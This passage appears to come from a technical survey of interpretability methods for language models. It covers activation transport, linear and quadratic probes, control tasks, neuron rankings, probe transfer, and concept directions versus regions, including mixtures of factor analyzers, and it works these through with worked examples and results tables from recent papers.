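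Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would share at most about 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate. The researchers used GPT-2 as a baseline because it can represent the meanings of words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated only language from everything else, which is some evidence that the finer divisions in the other models reflect more than vocabulary. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than those models, so versions of the same models from early in training would be a better baseline.

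These results suggest that estimated effects are a better guide than contrasts in activation to what a network uses. But the results describe sets of neurons that several tasks depend on, and don't show that inputs with similar activations form a category or that the distribution of a neuron's values matters.

### Moving a whole distribution

We can test a claim about distributions by giving one group's activations the distribution of another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Range masking removes the values that belong to a class, while *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with values from a different class.

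Their method comes from optimal transport, the theory behind Wasserstein distance. For one neuron, the best map from a source distribution to a target keeps every value's rank. A value that is higher than 70% of the source becomes the value that is higher than 70% of the target. If both distributions are normal, with means m_a and m_b and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, this gives

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b / σ_a) · (a − m_a)

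If the standard deviations are equal, T adds m_b − m_a to every value, which is 1.0 in the running example. Suppose instead that tool words have a standard deviation of 1.0 rather than 0.5. T then maps 1.5 to 2.0, 2.0 to 3.0 and 3.0 to 5.0. Adding only the difference in means would give 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0, which leaves the average correct but the spread too small.

Rodríguez and colleagues estimate a straight-line map of this kind from a few hundred sentences in each group, by fitting a line to the rank-matched values. They fit the layers in order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place, because changing one layer changes the input to the next. A strength λ controls how far the activations move:

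new value = (1 − λ) · a + λ · T(a)

At λ = 1, the activations should match the target distribution, so this intervention allows a more specific prediction than most do. If the model uses the target distribution to represent a concept, the effect should peak near λ = 1, and matching both the mean and the spread should work better than matching the mean alone.

The researchers tried this with seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The straight-line map did work best at about λ = 1, where another model classified a median of 87% of the generated sentences as containing the concept. Shifting the mean had its largest effect at about λ = 2.5. In the running example, that would move the average fruit word from 2.0 to 4.5, three standard deviations above the average tool word, so the shift works by pushing activations well beyond the values that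 the concept normally produces.

Elsewhere, matching the spread added little. The table compares the two methods at λ = 1 on the share of toxic continuations and on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| Measure and model | Unchanged | Mean shift | Straight-line map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
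| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the mean. For toxicity at least, the experiment gives no reason to think that the model uses anything about the distribution beyond its mean, even though the spreads of toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in Gemma. The interventions also slightly reduced general ability, lowering scores on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

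A successful transport shows that the new activations are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the model needs them. Ablation tests whether it does. The same output might also arise in other ways. A useful control would apply the maps to the wrong neurons, so that the changes are about as large but the target distributions are wrong.

The method also treats each neuron separately. Suppose fruit words produce the values (1, 0) or (0, 1) on two neurons, and tool words produce (1, 1) or (0, 0), with each pair equally common. Each neuron then has the same distribution for fruit as for tools, so the transport changes nothing, even though the two neurons together identify the group perfectly. Rodríguez and colleagues chose separate maps to save computation and memory, and they plan to study joint distributions next. A joint map would detect the difference, but estimating one for thousands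 of neurons would take far more than a few hundred sentences.

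## Distribution comparisons and probes

Estimating the joint distribution of thousands of neurons takes a huge number of examples, but researchers routinely use only a few hundred examples to train probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from the whole activation pattern. Most probes are linear: they multiply each neuron's value by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The usual kind, the logistic probe, uses the weights that make the labels of its training examples most probable. Fitting it doesn't require estimating the distribution of activations for each label, but in one standard case it gives the same answer as comparing those distributions.

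### When the two methods agree

Suppose that activation patterns have a normal distribution for fruit words and another for tool words, with means μ_F and μ_T and the same covariance matrix C. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a word with pattern x is a tool word are

ln [P(tool|x) / P(fruit|x)] = ln [p(x|tool) / p(x|fruit)] + ln [P(tool) / P(fruit)]

The logarithm of each normal density is −½ · (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) plus a constant that depends only on C. When we subtract one from the other, the constants cancel. The quadratic terms −½ · xᵀ C⁻¹ x also cancel, because both groups have the same C. Only linear terms in x and constants remain:

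log odds = wᵀx + b

w = C⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_F)

b = ln [P(tool) / P(fruit)] − ½ · (μ_Tᵀ C⁻¹ μ_T − μ_Fᵀ C⁻¹ μ_F)

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies this derivation to activations in language models. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the means and C and inserts them into the formula. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression on data of this kind finds the same w, except possibly for its length.

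For neuron 1 in the running example, w = 1.0/0.25 = 4 and b = −½ · (36 − 16) = −10 if fruit and tool words are equally common. The log odds are therefore 4 · (x − 2.5), so the cutoff is 2.5 and the accuracy is 84%, the same as when comparing the two curves. A logistic probe trained on enough words would have the same slope and threshold. The frequency of the categories affects only b, so if one word in a thousand were a tool word, the slope would still be 4, but the threshold would rise to about 4.2.

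With several neurons, a large probe weight doesn't prove that a neuron distinguishes the categories by itself, because C⁻¹ also takes into account correlations between neurons. For example, another invented neuron, neuron 4, has the same mean for fruit as for tools and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Its two conditional distributions are identical, but within each group its correlation with neuron 1 is 0.8. The difference in means for neurons 1 and 4 is (1, 0), while w is (11.1, −8.9). Subtracting neuron 4 removes much of the noise in neuron 1 and raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%.

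A successful linear probe doesn't show that the classes are normally distributed either. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out, normal distributions with equal covariances produce a linear boundary, but other distributions can too.

### Equal means and different spreads

The methods can disagree when the spreads differ. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2.0 for both animal words and vehicle words, but a standard deviation of 0.5 for animals and 1.5 for vehicles. The difference in means is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. If the groups are equally common, the best single threshold, at about 2.8, classifies 62% of the words correctly. A logistic probe could only guess, because its best slope is zero when the means are equal.

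Yet the neuron contains useful information, since values near 2.0 mostly come from animal words and extreme values mostly come from vehicle words. Two thresholds, at about 1.2 and 2.8, classify 74% of the words correctly. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the log odds of "vehicle" are

1.78 · (x − 2)² − 1.10

A logistic probe would find the same two thresholds if we gave it x² as a second input, and so would a probe with a hidden layer and enough data. Someone who compared only the means of the two distributions would miss the difference. The result depends on the shape we assume the categories have, and either approach can assume the wrong one. *WAQS* (2026) gives the general rule that, for normal classes, a linear probe is enough when the covariances are equal and a quadratic one is necessary when they differ.

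It is hard to say how common such cases are in real models. Recent studies of whether a statement is true mostly report a shift in the mean, but some of their tests could hardly have found any other kind of difference. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tried to detect false answers from the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed the direction of the difference in means. But removing that direction gives the two groups equal means, and the logistic regression they used for this analysis would then fail even if the groups' spreads were very different.

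Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared a linear probe with methods that can use differences in spread or shape, such as nearest neighbours. Across nine models, all of these methods came within 0.02 of the probe's AUROC. However, they ran the comparison in a subspace of a few dimensions, chosen for its covariance with the label. Choosing a subspace this way favours directions in which the means differ, so it may have discarded differences in spread before the comparison.

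A fairer test gives a nonlinear probe the whole activation pattern. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used this approach to predict whether medical answers were correct. On average, a probe with 128 hidden units had an AUROC only 0.037 higher than a linear probe. However, it was trained on about 800 examples, which may be too few to detect subtle differences in spread across thousands of neurons.

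### Labels, data and unknown categories

Conditional distributions and probes both require labels, though sometimes not many. Cho and colleagues classified answers by their distance to two centroids, one for correct and one for incorrect answers. For GPT-2, this gave an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. It did at least as well as a trained probe each time. With 400 examples from Qwen2-7B, the centroids reached 0.907 and the probe 0.894.

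Using the covariance matrix takes more data than training a linear probe, because for a layer of 4,096 neurons the matrix has millions of entries and the probe has 4,097 parameters. Giving each of the two classes its own matrix doubles the number of entries. Lee and colleagues compared several linear methods, using thousands of examples per dataset. The table shows averages over three models and three datasets.

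| Method | What it estimates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference in means | Two centroids | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | Two centroids and a simplified covariance matrix | 0.920 |
| Logistic probe | Weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic probe with a penalty on large weights | Weights, kept small | 0.952 |

The difference between the first two rows shows how much the relations between neurons add to the means. Most of the best probe's advantage therefore comes from information that the conditional distributions of single neurons leave out, as in the example with neuron 4. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of 0.032 between LDA and the best probe may come from distributions that aren't normal, or from the penalty, which in effect selects useful neurons. When they equalised the variance in every direction before fitting the probe, AUROC fell to 0.790, probably because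 this magnified noise.

The modelled distributions are more useful than the linear probe for inputs that belong to neither category. Suppose a word gives neuron 1 a value of 8.0. The probe's log odds are 22, so it would classify the word as a tool with near certainty. Under the conditional distributions, 8.0 is ten standard deviations above the mean for tools and twelve above the mean for fruit, so the word probably belongs to neither. However, a good fit to one category is weak evidence until we compare it with the alternative. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fitted normal distributions to hidden states for accepted and rejected answers, and the ratio of the two likelihoods worked better than either likelihood alone.

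Neither method can suggest a category that nobody has labelled, as clustering did with the pictures of people holding fish.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. Suppose it has to predict parts of speech, and "table" is nearly always a noun in the training text. If the activations identify the word "table", a flexible probe can learn to label it a noun even if the network does not represent nouns as a group.

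Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random tag from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "table" might always count as an adverb. They trained the same kind of probe on these random tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

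| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but over 21 on the random ones. It also made mistakes consistent with its greater flexibility, such as labelling "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, presumably because of the final "s".

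Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there. An untrained network scored 96.3%, almost as much as the second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6.

A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well on new text by memorising words. With shuffled labels, memorising words doesn't help, because one occurrence of "table" may be labelled a noun and the next an adverb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs, which leaves out the requirement that a word keep its label. If every input had its own random label, even a probe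 that memorised words perfectly would score at chance on new inputs and appear selective. Control tasks are less necessary when the training and test sets share no words, because a probe can't predict a random label for a new word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn a control task. It replaced the separate classifier with prompts to the model, which reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. The selectivity measure would rank prompting as the least selective method in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe, because the activations have to identify a word before anything can learn its random tag.

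Newer studies have adapted the idea to other things a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run recovers the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

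This makes position an unlikely explanation there. But selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control task imitates.

### Ranking neurons with and without a probe

Researchers also use probes to find the neurons that matter for a label. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method that trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights. As the example with neuron 4 shows, this method can rank a neuron highly just because it cancels noise in another neuron.

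*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) combines probes with distribution comparisons. For each label, such as "past tense", the probe fits a normal distribution to the activations, with its own mean and covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label given an activation. Because the covariances can differ between labels, this probe could separate the animal and vehicle words above.

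A normal distribution also makes it easy to get the distribution for any subset of neurons, by picking their entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues could therefore train once and then add neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved predictions on held-out data. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 neurons (coordinates of the final hidden state) this way with an ordinary neural probe would require training about 38,400 probes.

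They applied the method to grammatical properties in 36 languages. About 35 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could extract from BERT, and two neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present. But the normal distribution fit some neurons poorly. The estimated information sometimes fell when the researchers added a neuron, which the true information can't do. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later found that this probe did well with 10 neurons, but that with larger sets it did much worse than the paper's own probes.

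Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared both rankings with a third that needs no probe. The third ranks neurons by the absolute difference between their mean activations for two labels, summed over all pairs of labels. They tested multilingual BERT on 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical property, covering nine languages and three layers.

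Earlier studies had judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov also tested each probe with the other methods' rankings. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe, which fits normal distributions, did better with randomly chosen neurons than the linear probe did with its own best ones. In others, the opposite happened. A high score can therefore come from a good probe using a bad ranking. The Gaussian probe was also less selective once it had enough neurons, which suggests that it memorised more words. With small sets of neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The ranking by means usually came last in these cases.

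The order changed when they tested which neurons the model uses. They shifted the top neurons from the mean for one label towards the mean for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a prediction as a success if it kept the word but changed the property, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate once changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of changed neurons in brackets, both averaged over the three layers.

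| Property | Ranking by linear weights | Gaussian ranking | Ranking by means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 42% (57) | 34% (113) | 39% (30) |
| Spanish number | 26% (103) | 18% (93) | 33% (57) |
| Spanish gender | 28% (77) | 24% (80) | 35% (47) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for classifying with few neurons, was the worst here. This is good evidence that the neurons that make a property easiest to read aren't always the ones the model uses for it.

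This result is weaker evidence for ranking neurons by difference in means, because the intervention favours that method. It shifts each neuron in proportion to its difference in means, so ranking by means selects the neurons that will shift furthest. Swapping in activations from another word, as Han and colleagues did with activations from altered problems, would depend less on the ranking. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, ranking by linear weights did about as well as ranking by means.

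Lee and colleagues found that a probe using 200 neurons, about 5% of the total, reached 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC. But when they repeated the selection on different parts of the data, the top-20 lists shared only four neurons. Many different sets of neurons can apparently work about as well, so a neuron's place in one ranking may be weak evidence of its importance.

### When the inputs change

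A probe that works on one collection of text may fail on another. Mishra and colleagues tested which kinds of change matter for probes that classify medical answers as correct or incorrect. They trained the probes on textbook-style exam questions, for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions of the same kind. AUROC fell by about 0.10 when they had the questions rewritten as clinical notes, patients' questions and casual messages. It fell by 0.12 on one other collection of exam questions and by 0.21, close to chance, on another. It fell by only 0.03 on new medical specialties.

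The difference in means was slightly more robust than the logistic probe. Its score fell by an average of 0.075 across the new styles, compared with 0.095 for the logistic probe. On clinical notes, the hardest style, it scored 0.07 higher than the logistic probe. Mishra and colleagues think the logistic probe fitted the textbook style too closely.

In the example with neuron 4, the probe reached 95% accuracy by using the correlation between neurons 1 and 4. If that correlation disappears in a new corpus but the conditional distribution of each neuron stays the same, subtracting neuron 4 adds noise instead of removing it, and the probe's accuracy falls to 78%. The difference in means does not use neuron 4, so its accuracy stays at 84%.

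Cutoffs can also shift, as the one for neuron 1 did between recipes and news reports. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best cutoff on the probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

Probes transfer better when trained on several datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead restricted the probe to a few principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, some small sets of components transferred almost as well as a probe trained on the new data, but choosing them in advance was harder. When a language model picked components by reading the texts with the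 highest and lowest values, this closed 78% of the gap on one deception dataset but only 25% on another.

Whether a probe transfers depends on the distribution of the new inputs as well as on its weights. Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine between them is −0.92, so they look like opposites. But if the first neuron has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.01, the two probes rank almost all inputs in the same order. A better measure weights the cosine by the covariance matrix M of the new inputs:

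uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.995 here. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) computed it between a probe trained on one dataset and a second probe trained on new data, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first probe's AUROC on the new data was nearly a linear function of this correlation. The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because training the second probe requires labels for the new data.

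A probe can score lower on new inputs because the network represents them worse or because the inputs contain less information about the quantity being predicted. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) studied models for which the best possible predictions are known. For one quantity, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.34 when the inputs changed, and either explanation could account for the drop. The paper therefore compares each score with a floor and a ceiling computed for the same data. Conditional distributions need the same check, since two categories may overlap more in a new corpus just because its texts are more ambiguous.

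## Distribution comparisons and feature directions

The weights of a linear probe form a vector, and researchers often take such a vector to be how the network represents a concept. This is a stronger claim than that a probe can read the label. If v is the feature direction for "fruit", then adding v to an activation pattern x raises the strength of "fruit", v · x, by the same amount for every x, and changing x at right angles to v leaves that strength the same.

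If we instead describe a category as a region, a pattern belongs to it when it lies near the centroid, relative to how far the members normally spread in each direction. Suppose the fruit words have a centroid of (2, 0) on two neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each, and the feature direction is (1, 0).

| Pattern | Strength along the direction | Distance from the centroid, in standard deviations |
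|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 10 |

Measured along the direction, (6, 0) is the most fruit-like pattern and (2, 5) is as fruit-like as the centroid, but only (2, 0) falls inside the region that defines fruit.

### From concept vectors to concept regions

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate their activation patterns in one layer, and its weights give the vector v. The network needs no labels for stripes during its own training. To test whether stripes matter for a class such as "zebra", one computes for each zebra picture

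S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the picture's activation pattern and ∇h is the rate at which the network's zebra score changes with each neuron. The result is positive if a small step along v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out in these terms, is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Because the score counts only signs, a tiny positive effect in every picture gives the maximum score of 1. In the last layer before a linear output, ∇h is the same for every picture, so any vector, even a random one, scores either 0 or 1 unless it has no effect. A high score therefore means little without a comparison to the scores of random vectors.

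Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, objected to the assumption that a flat boundary separates the two sets of pictures. For example, a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras might place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1) on two neurons. A straight line can separate any one animal from any other, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference in means between striped and plain animals is zero, even though the network clearly keeps them apart.

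They replaced the vector with a region, using a kernel κ that is large for patterns that lie close together. The concept density at a pattern h is

ρ(h) = (average κ between h and the positive examples) − (average κ between h and the negative examples)

The density is about 0.37 at the tigers and zebras and −0.37 at the lions and cows, using the earlier MMD kernel at width 1. This method is close to Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, in which a new item belongs with the stored examples it most resembles. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which runs faster because it keeps only some of the examples. Rotating the activation space leaves the regions unchanged if the kernel depends only on distance. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that the regions describe the location of concepts more accurately than vectors do. They replace the TCAV score with the share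 of a class that falls inside the region, which measures overlap but not whether the concept affects the output.

The stripes example depends on the four animals lying in a plane, but a real layer has many more dimensions. Suppose a third neuron has the value 1 for tigers and 0 for the others. Then four times the third neuron minus the other two is 2 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows, so a single direction again separates the striped animals from the rest. In general, d neurons can hold d + 1 tight clusters arranged so that a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts a 2020 finding by Papyan and colleagues that trained classifiers approach such an arrangement in their final layer. The classes sit at the corners of a simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the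 tetrahedron. Any concept shared by whole classes would then be linearly separable. Crabbé and van der Schaar's objection therefore matters most for layers where many clusters share few dimensions, or where the members of one cluster differ on the concept.

### The case for directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Its main attraction is that a few directions can represent many combinations of concepts. If a text can have any combination of 20 properties, such as being in French, being a question or being about food, a network needs only 20 directions to represent them, but it would need about a million regions if each combination had its own. A layer can also have more directions than neurons if the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the cosine between two random directions has a standard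 deviation of only about 0.016, so thousands of extra directions interfere little with one another as long as few are in use at once. This idea, known as superposition, also explains polysemantic neurons, since each neuron contributes to many directions.

Directions can be used to represent categories as well as concepts that come in degrees or in opposite pairs. Park and colleagues started with opposite pairs. Using word pairs such as "king" and "queen", they found that contrasts like male and female correspond to directions. Their later work, summarised in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), builds categories from directions. In that work, a concept without an opposite, such as "animal", has a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A concept with several possible values is a polytope, typically a simplex, whose corners are the vectors of those values. *Language Models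 Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* adds that right angles encode hierarchy in this account.

In an invented example, the vector for "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "bird" is (3, 1, 0), "fish" is (3, 0, 1) and "mammal" is (3, −1, −1). The points for the three kinds form a triangle. The step from "animal" to each kind, such as (0, 1, 0) for "bird", is perpendicular to the animal vector, so a network can change a representation from "bird" to "fish" without changing its component along the animal vector.

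The definite length brings this account closer to one that defines categories as regions. If every animal has a projection of about 3, a pattern with a projection of 9 lies outside the range where animals are found, rather than being three times as much of an animal. A direction and a typical value therefore give some information about where the category lies, but none about how widely its members are spread.

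Experiments with people also suggest that directions make better units than neurons. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), 560 participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit of the image classifier ResNet50 and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. They did better when the unit was a direction than when it was a single neuron, especially in the deepest layers. The directions came from dictionary learning, which rebuilds activation patterns from a small set of learned directions. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for the correct class more than removing a neuron did. The procedure favored directions somewhat, because the researchers paired each neuron with the direction that most often dominated the neuron's top 300 pictures. The study didn't test regions, so it doesn't show whether people would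 find those easier still.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that some concepts are inherently multi-dimensional, so no single direction can capture them. For example, if the days of the week form a ring, with Sunday next to Monday, any single direction places two days from opposite sides of the ring at nearly the same point. Two directions together describe the ring, but a list of separate directions doesn't show that these two belong together.

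### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a layer as a large collection of regions, found without labels. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from 1996 that assumes each activation pattern arises as follows:

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centroid of component k. The matrix W_k has R columns, called loadings, which are the directions in which patterns of that component mainly vary. The vector z contains R coordinates with a standard normal distribution, and ε is independent noise on each neuron, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all components share. The covariance matrix of component k is therefore

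C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

and the density of activation patterns is

p(x) = Σ π_k · N(x | μ_k, C_k)

where N is the normal density and π_k is the share of patterns that come from component k. This form needs far less data than a full covariance matrix. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, ten loadings have 40,960 entries instead of 8.4 million.

The probability that a pattern came from component k is its responsibility:

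R_k(x) = π_k · N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ π_j · N(x | μ_j, C_j)

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, as in the fruit and tool example, but the components come from the data instead of labels. If neuron 1 has a value of 2.2, the responsibilities are 0.77 for the fruit component and 0.23 for the tool component. Responsibilities always sum to 1, so they have the same weakness as the probe for values far from both groups. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the model may assign an unusual pattern to the nearest component even if none fits. The density p(x) would be tiny in that case, which would reveal the problem.

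Once a pattern has a component, the model splits it into the centroid and a local offset. Take a component with centroid (4, 1), one loading w = (1, 2) and a noise variance of 1 on each neuron. The pattern (5.2, 3.4) differs from the centroid by (1.2, 2.4). The estimated coordinate is

z = w · (x − μ) / (1 + w · w) = 6 / 6 = 1

so the offset is (1, 2) and the model rebuilds the pattern as (5, 3). A coordinate of 1.2 would have reproduced it exactly, but the model attributes part of the distance to noise. With several loadings, only the space they span is well defined. One can rotate the loadings within that space without changing the covariance matrix, so a single loading has no guaranteed meaning.

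Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such models on the vectors that pass between layers, at two depths each in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, and each component had ten loadings. The researchers started from k-means centroids, then adjusted all the parameters to maximize the probability of 100 million activation patterns from the Pile. With 32,000 components, there were about 3,000 patterns per component on average.

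Some components are narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others are broad, such as one for film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the genre centroid made the model more likely to produce words like "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance". Then moving it along one loading favoured "fantasy" and "RPG", while another loading favoured "detective" and "spy". Llama's components mostly covered broad topics regardless of how many components were used, while Gemma's mostly narrowed to specific tokens as the number of components grew.

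A concept may also cover several components. Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from the 8,000-component models and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%, so about 39% of all the neighbours matched. They conclude that concepts often extend over several neighbouring regions, such as separate regions for happiness and surprise within a larger area for emotions.

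The figures don't include the share of matches among randomly chosen components, which would be above zero because GPT-5-mini could accept themes that were clearly related but not the same. A concept that covers several components can also be linear, since a single direction could separate all the emotion components from the rest, just as one separated tigers and zebras from the other animals once there was a third neuron. Someone still has to decide where the area for emotions ends, which is the problem of choosing the number of clusters again, at a higher level.

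### Two interpretable parts or many uninterpretable ones

An SAE rebuilds a pattern from many features, while an MFA mostly needs one centroid and one offset. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each reconstruction people can interpret by dividing the summed length of the interpretable parts by that of all the parts. Averaged over 50 patterns per method, the MFA scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

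These numbers come from different tests. For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether the feature's published description was relevant to the token in its context. For an MFA offset, graduate students compared the ten patterns closest to a given pattern within the component with the ten furthest away, and judged whether the close ones shared a concept that the distant ones lacked. An SAE feature can fail its test because its description is wrong, as were the descriptions of some of the coffee features that Ronge and colleagues examined. An offset has no prior description that could be wrong, and patterns that lie close together tend to look alike anyway.

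Weighting by length also helps the MFA. If a centroid has a length of 100 and an offset has a length of 20, an interpretable centroid gives a score of 0.83 even if the offset is meaningless. Much of the centroid's length may come from what all tokens have in common, which carries no information about the category. An SAE puts most of that shared part into a constant term, which the score leaves out. We can fairly conclude that the MFA gives a much shorter description of each pattern, but the ratio of 0.96 to 0.29 doesn't reliably measure how much clearer that description is. Giving the same judges the same task for both methods, such as identifying the context that a part came from, would produce a better measure.

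A short description could also be less accurate. SAEs rebuilt activations with less error than MFAs in some of Shafran and colleagues' results and with more in others, although the paper says SAEs had less error in all settings. In layer 6 of Gemma, the SAE's mean squared error was 0.59 and that of the largest MFA was 0.80. In layer 18 of Gemma, the MFA was slightly better, at 4.48 against 4.60, and in layer 8 of Llama, all three sizes of MFA had errors of 0.005 or less, compared with 0.023 for the SAE. K-means with the same number of centroids had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of each MFA, so the loadings capture real structure within the regions.

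### Locating a variable

To test whether regions affect the model's output, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that measures whether a method can isolate one piece of information. In the RAVEL part, that information is an attribute of an entity, such as the continent a city is in. The test replaces the relevant part of the activation with the same part from a run about another city. If the method has isolated the continent, the model's answer about the continent should change while its other answers stay the same. In the multiple-choice part (MCQA), the information is the position of the correct answer.

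The methods differ in the parts they can swap. PCA swaps principal components, and an SAE swaps its features. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to learn which parts to swap. On its own, it selects among individual neurons, but it also selects the parts for the SAE and MFA. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the most flexible, because it uses the labelled examples to train new directions for the task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

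| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
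| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in every row and DBM in five of the eight. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large ones trained on the Pile. They tried 25 and 50 components for RAVEL and 100 and 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best setting. The SAEs learned their features from general text, so part of the MFA's advantage may come from being trained on the task.

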